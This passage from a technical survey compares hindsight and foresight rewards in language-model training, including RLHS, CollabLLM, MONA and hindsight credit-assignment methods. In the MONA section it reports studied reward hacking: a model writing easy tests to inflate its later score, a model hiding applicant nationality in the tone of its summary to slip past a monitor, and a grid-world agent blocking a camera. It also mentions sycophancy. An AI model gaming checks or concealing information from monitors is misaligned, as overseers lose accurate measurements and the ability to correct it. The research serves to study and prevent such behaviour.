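In practice the two problems overlap, because hindsight can also be partial. Liang and colleagues give an example in which a customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both have them, but A costs $950 and B costs $770. The assistant trained with partial hindsight said that only A met the requirement. The customer bought A, and a check would have confirmed that it had the right racks. The purchase has a true utility of 770/950 = 0.81, but the customer sees no sign that B would also have met the requirement for $180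 less.

Oracle hindsight can expose this omission in a simulated shop, where every alternative is listed. Outside a simulation, someone who takes a job on a chatbot's advice can't observe how the other offers would have worked out. A simulator could try to show those outcomes too, but then the rating would depend even more on the simulator's accuracy.

### Scoring a reply by simulated conversations

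The consequence that matters may also be the rest of the conversation. *CollabLLM* (2025) scores each reply by simulating how the conversation could continue. If g is the user's goal, $t_{1:j}$ is the conversation up to and including reply $m_j$, and f is a possible continuation, the reward is

$$r(m_j)=\mathbb{E}_{f\sim P(\cdot\mid t_{1:j})}\left[R^*(t_{1:j},f\mid g)\right],$$

where $R^*$ scores a complete conversation. A clarifying question may seem less useful than an immediate answer, but it earns a higher reward if the simulated conversations that follow it tend to end better.

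*CollabLLM*'s reward is close to the averaged reward of Gao and colleagues, but *CollabLLM* generates the futures as text and scores the whole conversation. It can average several continuations of the same reply before training on that reply, whereas RLHS leaves the averaging to the reward model, which receives one outcome per conversation.

Each score already accounts for later turns, so training should maximise each reply's score separately, as with an advantage. The scores also depend on the simulator, so if simulated users are more patient than real ones, the assistant may learn to ask too many questions.

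### The case for rewarding foresight

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) recommend nearly the opposite in *MONA*. They are concerned with *reward hacking*, where an agent earns a high reward by doing something its designers wouldn't want. A multi-step plan can be especially hard to detect because each step may look harmless.

Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), trains each action on its own reward and ignores rewards from later steps, as if the discount factor were 0. So that the agent can still learn useful long-term behaviour, an overseer adds a reward for actions that seem likely to help later:

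$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_a\left[r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)\right].$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. The approval can reflect a forecast, but it must not depend on the observed consequences of the action.

One task in the MONA paper has a language model write tests for a program and then write the program. An evaluator checks that the tests are correct but not that they are thorough. Suppose the tests earn 1 point whether they are easy or thorough, and the program then earns 1 point on easy tests or 0.6 on thorough ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours easy tests because they lead to a total of 2 points instead of 1.6. MONA rewards the test-writing step only with the 1 point for the tests, so training gives the model no incentive to make its later work easier.

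In the experiment, the model trained with the ordinary method earned a higher measured reward but wrote worse programs, according to separate high-quality tests. Farquhar and colleagues had weakened the starting model by telling it to act as a bad programmer, so the experiment shows that the hack can happen but doesn't measure how often it would occur in normal use.

A second task is closer to hindsight simulation. A model rewrites a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan from the rewritten text. The correct decision always matches the applicant's nationality but matches the sign of their cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

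With ordinary training, the model learned to signal the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary. In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, it described the Welsh applicant's finances favourably and the English applicant's with concern. Changing the nationality without changing the correct decision made this model much less accurate, but had little effect on the model trained with MONA.

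Farquhar and colleagues then based the approval on simulated outcomes. After the model rewrote an application, a fixed copy of a model made the loan decision, and the result became the reward for the rewriting step. The model again learned to hide the nationality in the tone, even though it still optimised only one step at a time. This experiment shows how hindsight can reward a hidden strategy that a rater would not knowingly approve.

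MONA's result on this task provides less evidence that the overseer's foresight helps. Farquhar and colleagues once accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that it favoured mentions of nationality, and the results barely changed. Most of MONA's benefit here therefore seems to come from ignoring later rewards rather than from the monitor.

The overseer's foresight matters more in their grid world, where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box in the hole, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then get reward for pushing in both. Agents that took more future steps into account were more likely to learn this trick. But when the overseer's approval was noisier, agents had to look further ahead to complete the task at all. An overseer's poor foresight therefore makes it harder to avoid reward hacking without losing useful behaviour.

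### When each worry dominates

MONA would not fix the vacuum cleaner example, because the false claim is a single reply and a customer who believes it will approve of it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA can't prevent such one-step failures, including sycophancy, where a chatbot tells users what they want to hear. They also prove that the agent still has an incentive to influence its current approval, though not later states and rewards.

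A direct response to Liang and colleagues argues that raters should still use foresight when judging future superhuman systems, with other methods to catch one-step failures. One option is to give the rater better information or help from another AI system. In the shopping task, this could simply mean showing the rater the product listing.

One proposed ranking orders ways of producing approval by their expected safety. In the safest, overseers predict how they would complete the task themselves after the agent's action. In a less restrictive version, they predict how useful the action will be if the agent continues the task. Showing overseers simulated outcomes ranks lower, and letting them observe the real outcome of the whole task ranks last because it recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

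RLHS most resembles a simulation in which the overseer takes the later actions, since the customer makes the purchase. Farquhar and colleagues warn that in that setup an agent can learn to nudge the overseer into completing a harmful plan. This is a particular concern for an advice chatbot, which is meant to influence the user's next decision.

Hindsight is more useful when the outcome is easier to verify than to predict and the assistant can't change how it is measured, such as whether a vacuum cleaner has a cord. Foresight is safer when an agent can interfere with the measurement, or when success depends on a long plan that the overseer doesn't understand. For an agent told to make a profit online, a rising bank balance would be misleading evidence if the money came from fraud.

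An overseer who judges plans by foresight can also reject good ones. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, a brilliant Go move that experts at first took for a mistake. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance, whereas training on the result of the game could reward it. Training on the result was safe in this case because the rules of Go define winning exactly. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first.

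## Scoring the steps of a reasoning chain or agent run after it ends

RLHS simulates consequences because they usually come long after the conversation. For a maths problem or an online purchase, a program can check the result as soon as the language model finishes its attempt. The scorer is needed only during training, so it can read the whole attempt before scoring the first step. Lucky and unlucky endings average out over repeated attempts at the same task, so training doesn't need a separate model of possible futures.

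*Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), a common training method for such tasks, uses only the final result. It samples a group of attempts at the same task, often eight, and gives attempt i the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

Every action in the attempt gets this number, mistakes included.

### Reading the later steps

A process reward model usually scores a step of a solution from the question and the steps before it. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, add a second pass over the same solution with its steps in reverse order. In that pass, the model has already read the later steps when it reaches step $s_t$. The final score mixes the two results:

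$$r_t=\sigma_t\,f(s_t\mid q,s_{<t})+(1-\sigma_t)\,f(s_t\mid q,s_{>t}),$$

where q is the question and f is the scoring network, which both passes share. A small extra network, the gate, computes the weight $\sigma_t$ from the internal states of both passes. It learned to rely more on the reversed pass for early steps and more on the forward pass for late ones. The gate adds 0.3% to the number of parameters. Running the passes in parallel adds only about 5% to the scoring time, though it doubles the computation.

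Zhang and colleagues tested the model by having it choose the best of 8 to 128 finished solutions, with each solution given the score of its weakest step. They ran the test in 54 settings, combining three base models, three training losses, three sources of solutions and two maths benchmarks. The reported average gain of 10.6% is relative; average accuracy rose by 3.3 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the base model.

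They also tested whether the model could find the first mistake in a solution, using four sets of problems and three losses. The relative gains in these 12 settings averaged 37.7%, but a few low starting scores inflate this figure. In one setting, the score rose by 147%, from 13.3 to 32.9. The average score rose by 23%, from 24.6 to 30.2.

Doubling the computation might improve results even without the later steps, so Zhang and colleagues compared their bidirectional model with pairs of forward models and pairs of reversed models. It beat the better pair in all 12 comparisons, by 0.4 to 4.8 points. This is good evidence that reading in the two directions catches different errors.

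Their worked example is less convincing, because a careful reader could have rejected the wrong step without seeing anything that came later. A solution computes the first terms of a sequence as 1, 3, 7 and 15, then guesses the formula 2n − 1 and "proves" it by induction. The forward pass scored the guess 1.00, while the reversed pass scored it 0.29. But the formula gives 5 for the third term, which the solution had already computed as 7.

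These experiments cover choosing solutions and finding errors, not training a policy. Training would add a risk, because the policy also generates the later steps and could learn to produce endings that make bad early steps look sound.

BiRM, from *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025), is called bidirectional but reads only the steps so far. Its score is a weighted sum of two estimates, one of whether those steps are correct and one of the chance that the solution will end in the right answer. Information about the future comes only from the training labels, for example the share of eight sampled continuations that reach the right answer.

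BiRM averages over futures, as a value function does, and can guide a search while the solution is unfinished. With a 7-billion-parameter base model, using BiRM to choose the best of 512 solutions gave 50.4% accuracy on a set of Chinese exam questions, compared with 47.3% for an ordinary process reward model.

For agents, the most useful evidence may come from outside the model. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) uses a judge to score each turn based on what came next, such as the user's reply or a tool's output. An error message is good evidence that a command was wrong, and the agent can't easily avoid it by sounding persuasive. A user's thanks is weaker evidence, since the shopping experiments showed how satisfied people can be before they discover a mistake.

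### How an outcome changes the odds of an action

*Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan et al.) scores an action by comparing how often the agent takes it in general with how often the agent took it in runs that ended a certain way. If the action is more common in successful runs than in general, it probably helps. This method doesn't require looking for mistakes in the step.

Let z be the way a run ends and R(z) its reward, with no discount and no earlier rewards. The Q-value of action a in state s is

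$$Q(s,a)=\sum_z P(z\mid s,a)\,R(z).$$

Let h(a | s, z) be the *hindsight probability*, meaning the probability that the agent took a in state s, given that the run ended in z. As with the latent codes earlier, Bayes' rule gives P(z | s, a) as P(z | s) multiplied by h(a | s, z)/π(a | s). Substituting this into the sum above gives the identity:

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P(\cdot\mid s)}\left[\frac{h(a\mid s,z)}{\pi(a\mid s)}\,R(z)\right].$$

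Suppose an agent can answer a question by either searching for information or guessing, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The agent searches 20% of the time. It answers correctly 90% of the time when it searches and 15% of the time when it guesses, so its overall success rate is 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.30.

| | Search | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the action, π | 0.20 | 0.80 |
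| Chance of success after it | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Probability of the action given success, h | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Ratio h/π | 3 | 0.5 |
| Ratio × overall success rate | 0.90 | 0.15 |

The last row recovers the Q-values. A guess has a ratio of 0.5 even in a run where it happened to be right, so using the exact ratio avoids mistaking luck for skill. The identity averages over runs that began with either action, so a run that began with a guess still provides information about searching.

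### How much credit a step can have

Since h can't exceed 1, the ratio can't exceed 1/π. If the agent already had a 95% chance of taking an action, learning the outcome can raise that probability by at most a factor of about 1.05.

*Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit on the average change from π to h, measured by KL divergence. This average, taken over outcomes, equals the mutual information between the next token and the outcome, so it can't exceed the token's entropy, a measure of how uncertain the policy was. In the search example, the outcome carries 0.30 bits of information about the agent's choice, out of a maximum of 0.72. If the agent chose one option 99% of the time, the maximum would be only 0.08 bits.

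Entropy is only an upper bound on how much information a choice carries about the answer. For example, a policy may give two synonyms equal probability even though the choice between them has no effect on the answer.

To see which tokens a model learns most from, He and colleagues trained a 7B maths model on only some of its tokens, grouped by whether the attempt succeeded and whether the model was confident or uncertain about the token. On successful attempts, training on confident tokens took 5.5 times as many steps as training on uncertain ones to reach the same average accuracy. On failed attempts, training on uncertain tokens was about 1.5 times as fast as training on confident ones.

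The experiment supports concentrating on uncertain tokens, but not necessarily because they carry more hindsight credit. He and colleagues note that a confident token also tends to produce a smaller gradient, since the policy has little probability left to move. Their training method gives uncertain tokens more weight and never estimates h.

### Getting the hindsight probability from a prompt

Estimating h by counting would require many runs through the same state. Three methods from 2026 instead use the language model itself to estimate it. After a run ends, they add the outcome to the prompt, feed in the recorded action and read the probability that the model assigns to each of the action's tokens. This takes little compute because the model doesn't have to generate anything new.

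Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, call their version HCAPO. The score of an action with L tokens $y_1,\dots,y_L$ is

$$p^H=\exp\left(\frac{1}{cL}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\log\pi(y_j\mid\text{context},\text{outcome},y_{<j})\right).$$

Dividing by L stops long actions from scoring low just because they are long. Setting the constant c to 5 brings high and low scores closer together. HCAPO then divides each score by the average score in the same run, limits the result to between 0.8 and 1.2, and multiplies it by the run's discounted reward. It normalises these values across the group and adds them to the GRPO advantage.

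The identity needs a different denominator from HCAPO's, which averages h over different actions in different states, all with the same outcome. Tan and colleagues justify this average by pointing out that averaging h over all possible outcomes gives π, but that holds for a fixed action and state.

*RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) computes the missing probability. It scores each action with and without the outcome in the prompt, takes the ratio of the two scores, and divides it by the run's average ratio. It then applies the same limits and multiplies by the discounted reward. It compares the result only with those for actions taken from nearly identical states in other attempts at the same task, and adds this local advantage to the GRPO advantage.

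Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR*, work with single tokens and need only one attempt per task. Let p be the model's probabilities for the next token in the original context, and q its probabilities after it has also seen the rest of the run and the checker's verdict. The advantage of a token is

$$A=(R-b)\,\frac{\text{JSD}(p,q)}{\log 2},$$

where b is the average reward of earlier attempts. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, JSD, is the average KL divergence of p and q from their midpoint. After division by log 2, it is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no tokens in common.

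An invented example shows how much these rules differ. A successful run has three steps, each a choice between two tokens. One step is obvious from the start, one is decisive, and one is a mistake the agent later overcomes.

| | Obvious | Decisive | Mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without the outcome | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Probability with the outcome | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Ratio in the identity | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.33 |
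| HCAPO weight | 1.13 | 1.03 | 0.83 |
| RELACE weight | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| Hindsight-Privileged RLVR weight | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

HCAPO gives the obvious step the most credit, and more than 1.05, the maximum possible for an action with a 95% probability. RELACE picks out the decisive step, but its limits make the obvious and mistaken steps look the same. Hindsight-Privileged RLVR reinforces the mistaken step as strongly as the decisive one because its divergence does not depend on the direction of the change.

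HCAPO and RELACE also depart from the identity by multiplying an action's ratio by the reward of the run that contains it, whereas the identity averages over runs that began with any action. In the search example, searching has a ratio of 3 and succeeds 90% of the time, so the product averages 3 × 0.9 = 2.7. For guessing, it averages 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075. Searching still ranks above guessing, but it now scores 36 times as high instead of 6 times, because its success counts in both the ratio and the reward. Keeping the ratio within the limits of 0.8 and 1.2 reduces the factor to 9.

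### Benchmark gains

Like Tan and colleagues, Chakrabarti and Indurthi trained the 1.5 and 7 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5. In ALFWorld, the agent carries out household tasks in a text simulation, and in WebShop it buys a product that matches a description. The table gives success rates in percent. GiGPO compares actions taken from matching states, without hindsight scores.

| | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
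|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, HCAPO paper | 72.8 | 77.6 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO, HCAPO paper | 86.7 | 90.8 | 65.0 | 72.8 |
| HCAPO | 87.0 | 91.4 | 68.5 | 73.8 |
| GRPO, RELACE paper | 77.9 | 83.3 | 71.4 | 75.0 |
| GiGPO, RELACE paper | 90.9 | 94.3 | 73.8 | 78.4 |
| RELACE | 96.4 | 97.7 | 79.4 | 82.3 |

HCAPO beats GRPO by a large margin but GiGPO by only 0.3 to 3.5 points, which suggests that comparing individual steps matters more than the hindsight scores. The HCAPO and RELACE papers both copied these baseline results from earlier work, and the copied numbers differ between the two papers. On WebShop, the GRPO results in the RELACE paper are better than HCAPO's results at both model sizes.

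RELACE leads GiGPO by 3.4 to 5.6 points, but it also uses a discount factor of 0.6, compared with GiGPO's 0.95. With a factor of 0.6, each additional step from the end reduces an action's value by 40%. Before smoothing, even the highest hindsight weight, 1.2, can't offset one extra step, because 1.2 × 0.6 = 0.72 is still less than the lowest weight, 0.8. Much of the local signal may therefore reward finishing quickly.

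The comparison with HCAPO also favors RELACE. Tan and colleagues describe an optional version of HCAPO that averages each step's value with the next step's. This smoothing raised the 7B model's ALFWorld result from 91.4% to 96.9%. RELACE uses it too, but its results table lists HCAPO without it. With smoothing in both, RELACE's lead on the 7B model falls from 6.3 points to 0.8. On the 1.5B model, smoothing barely helped HCAPO, and RELACE's lead remains about 9 points.

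High scores here also depend on familiarity with the environment. In the RELACE paper, GPT-5.6 Sol, with no training on either environment, succeeded on 86.0% of ALFWorld tasks but only 25.3% of WebShop tasks, far below the small trained models.

Chen and colleagues compared their method, Hindsight-Privileged RLVR, with GRPO on Qwen3 models. They used one training run for each result and reported the best of four checkpoints. Each cell gives the Hindsight-Privileged RLVR score first, then the GRPO score.

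| Model size | Mathematics | Code | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 38.9 / 37.8 | 25.1 / 25.8 | 30.6 / 38.7 |
| 4B | 62.3 / 60.1 | 37.2 / 37.3 | 61.7 / 68.2 |
| 8B | 65.7 / 63.1 | 38.9 / 40.7 | 62.5 / 65.3 |

The method's main benefit is that it trains faster, because it samples one attempt per task instead of the eight GRPO uses. At 8B parameters, training was 1.2 times as fast as GRPO on mathematics, 1.5 times on code and 2.3 times on ALFWorld. The method can also learn from tasks where all eight GRPO attempts would succeed or all would fail. GRPO learns nothing from these tasks because every advantage is zero, which probably explains why 49% of the recorded gradients in its 8B ALFWorld run were zero.

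Both benefits, however, come from comparing a single attempt with the average of earlier ones, which doesn't require hindsight. Chen and colleagues prove that this comparison gives an update that is correct on average when every token has the same weight, but adding the hindsight weights removes that guarantee.

### Whether the prompted probability is right

How a run ended is evidence about what the agent did in it. If a prompted model gave the true hindsight probabilities, the actions the agent took should become more likely, on average, once the model is told the ending. The average rise in their log-probability equals the mutual information between the actions and the ending, which is never negative.

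The RELACE paper reports the opposite. In the 1.5B WebShop run, the average action score over the first 50 training steps was 0.92, and the average score with the outcome in the prompt was 0.28. Over the last 50 steps, the averages were 0.92 and 0.69. This comparison assumes that the "action score" is the one without the outcome, and it is inexact because the scores adjust for length. Even so, such a large drop when the outcome is added is hard to reconcile with true hindsight probabilities.

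The wording of the prompt may explain much of the drop. RELACE's hindsight prompt replaces the original task with an instruction to reach the final page or observation. The model then estimates how likely an agent with that goal would be to take the action, not how likely the original agent was to have taken it. If two routes lead to the same page, the true hindsight probabilities depend on which route the original agent usually takes, but the prompted model may assign a higher probability to the route that looks better for reaching the page.

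A drop that affects every step equally does no harm, because RELACE divides by the run's average. The scores could therefore still rank the steps usefully. Chakrabarti and Indurthi describe them as practical proxies, not exact probabilities. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that adding the outcome creates unfamiliar prompts and that small models may judge past actions less precisely.

Even exact probabilities can mislead if the outcome is described in too much detail. Suppose a search returns ten equally suitable products and the agent clicks one at random. The final page shows that product, so the hindsight probability of the click is 1 and its ratio is 10. The identity still holds, because only a tenth of runs end on that page. But a method that multiplies the ratio by the reward of the same run gives a large bonus to an arbitrary choice. Describing the outcome only as "success" would avoid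 this, because success is equally likely after each of the ten clicks.

Hindsight-Privileged RLVR has the same difficulty within a piece of text. If a solution calls its unknown x, later lines reveal that choice, so the model's predictions at the point where it chose the name can change a lot, even though any other letter would have worked as well. For agents, Chen and colleagues leave out the observation right after an action because it could reveal the action, but later observations can reveal it too.

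### Credit for whatever came before success

Suppose an agent opens the fridge at the start of every household task, whether or not it needs anything from it. The exact ratio for this action is 1, because it occurs equally often in successful and failed runs. Unlike RELACE, HCAPO doesn't account for how likely the action was to begin with, so it would give the action extra credit if the prompted model assigned it a high probability.

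Both methods also apply a "do-no-harm" mask, which sets negative local advantages to zero in successful runs, so hindsight can raise a step's advantage there but can't lower it. A blunder in a successful run therefore keeps the full positive advantage from GRPO, and training still makes it more likely.

In a failed run, the hindsight weights usually have no effect, because the reward is zero and so every step's value is zero whatever its weight. A step in a failed run can still score lower than steps in successful attempts from the same state, but the hindsight score doesn't help find the step that caused the failure. Hindsight-Privileged RLVR, by contrast, redistributes blame within failed attempts. But as with credit, each step's share depends only on how much the predictions change, so a good step can get much of the blame.

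Tan and colleagues offer two signs that HCAPO removes useless actions. The share of "redundant" actions fell during training, and the average WebShop run shortened to about 5.8 steps, compared with 7.8 for GRPO. But they count an action as redundant when its hindsight score is 0.9 or lower, and the model being trained provides that score, so the share could fall just because the model became more confident. HCAPO's discount also favours shorter successful runs, so runs could have shortened without hindsight scoring.

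### Comparing steps with those in successful runs

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Actions*, avoid prompting the model with the outcome. Their method, Hindsight Policy Optimization (HPO), uses a separate network to turn each state and action into a vector, so that two differently worded searches for the same fact end up close together. It then compares the steps in successful runs with all steps by looking for the scoring function v that best separates them:

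$$\max_{v}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{successful}}[v]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}[v].$$

The function's scores for two steps may differ by at most the distance between the steps' vectors, so similar steps get similar scores. This also limits how much the scores can vary, whereas the ratio h/π can become very large for a rare action. HPO normalises the scores and mixes them with the GRPO advantage.

On seven question-answering benchmarks that allow searching, the average score rose from 34.7 with GRPO to 39.2 with HPO for a 3B model, and from 39.5 to 43.9 for a 7B model. These figures are for the version of HPO that takes its successful examples from a fixed collection of runs by the initial model. In a crafting game, the same version raised the success rate from 81% to 86% for a 3B model and from 87% to 93% for a 7B model.

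Jiang and colleagues then trained the 3B model on the step scores alone, without the results of the new runs. Its reward rose steadily and ended only slightly below that of a model trained on outcomes, so the scores must contain useful information. It is less clear that the scores assign credit well, because moving towards successful examples is a form of imitation, and the paper's main comparisons don't include a model that simply imitates the same runs.

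HPO can also give an action a high score just because the situation was easy. Steps from easy questions are common in successful runs, so even a careless search on an easy question may score higher than a good one on a hard question. The formula, as Jiang and colleagues write it, subtracts one overall average from the scores, not a separate average for each state.

### The controls that are missing

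We could test whether information about the outcome helps by giving the scorer the ending of a different run. If training worked just as well, the benefit would have to come from something else, such as the discount or the comparison between similar states. Setting every hindsight weight to 1 and changing nothing else would test whether the weights matter.

None of the three papers that prompt a model with the outcome reports a test with shuffled or removed outcomes. Tan and colleagues varied the strength of HCAPO's entire step-level term. On ALFWorld with the 1.5B model, success rose from 72.8% without the term to 79.7%, 84.4% and 87.0% as they strengthened it. These gains can't be attributed to the hindsight weight alone, because the term also contains the discounted reward, which the weight can change by at most 20%.

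In RELACE's ablation on WebShop with the 1.5B model, weighting by the hindsight score alone gave a success rate of 75.8%, compared with 73.8% for GiGPO. The full method, which also divides by the original probability, reached 79.4%. The division therefore seems to help, as the identity suggests, but the gain is not much larger than the reported variation of 2.7 points between RELACE's own runs. Every version with hindsight weights also still had the true outcome.

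Chen and colleagues say that giving every token equal weight would test their weighting scheme, and that changing the future shown to the scorer would test where its information comes from, but they report neither experiment. The equal-weight test would be especially useful because it would still sample only one attempt, and so would show whether hindsight adds anything beyond the savings from single-attempt sampling.
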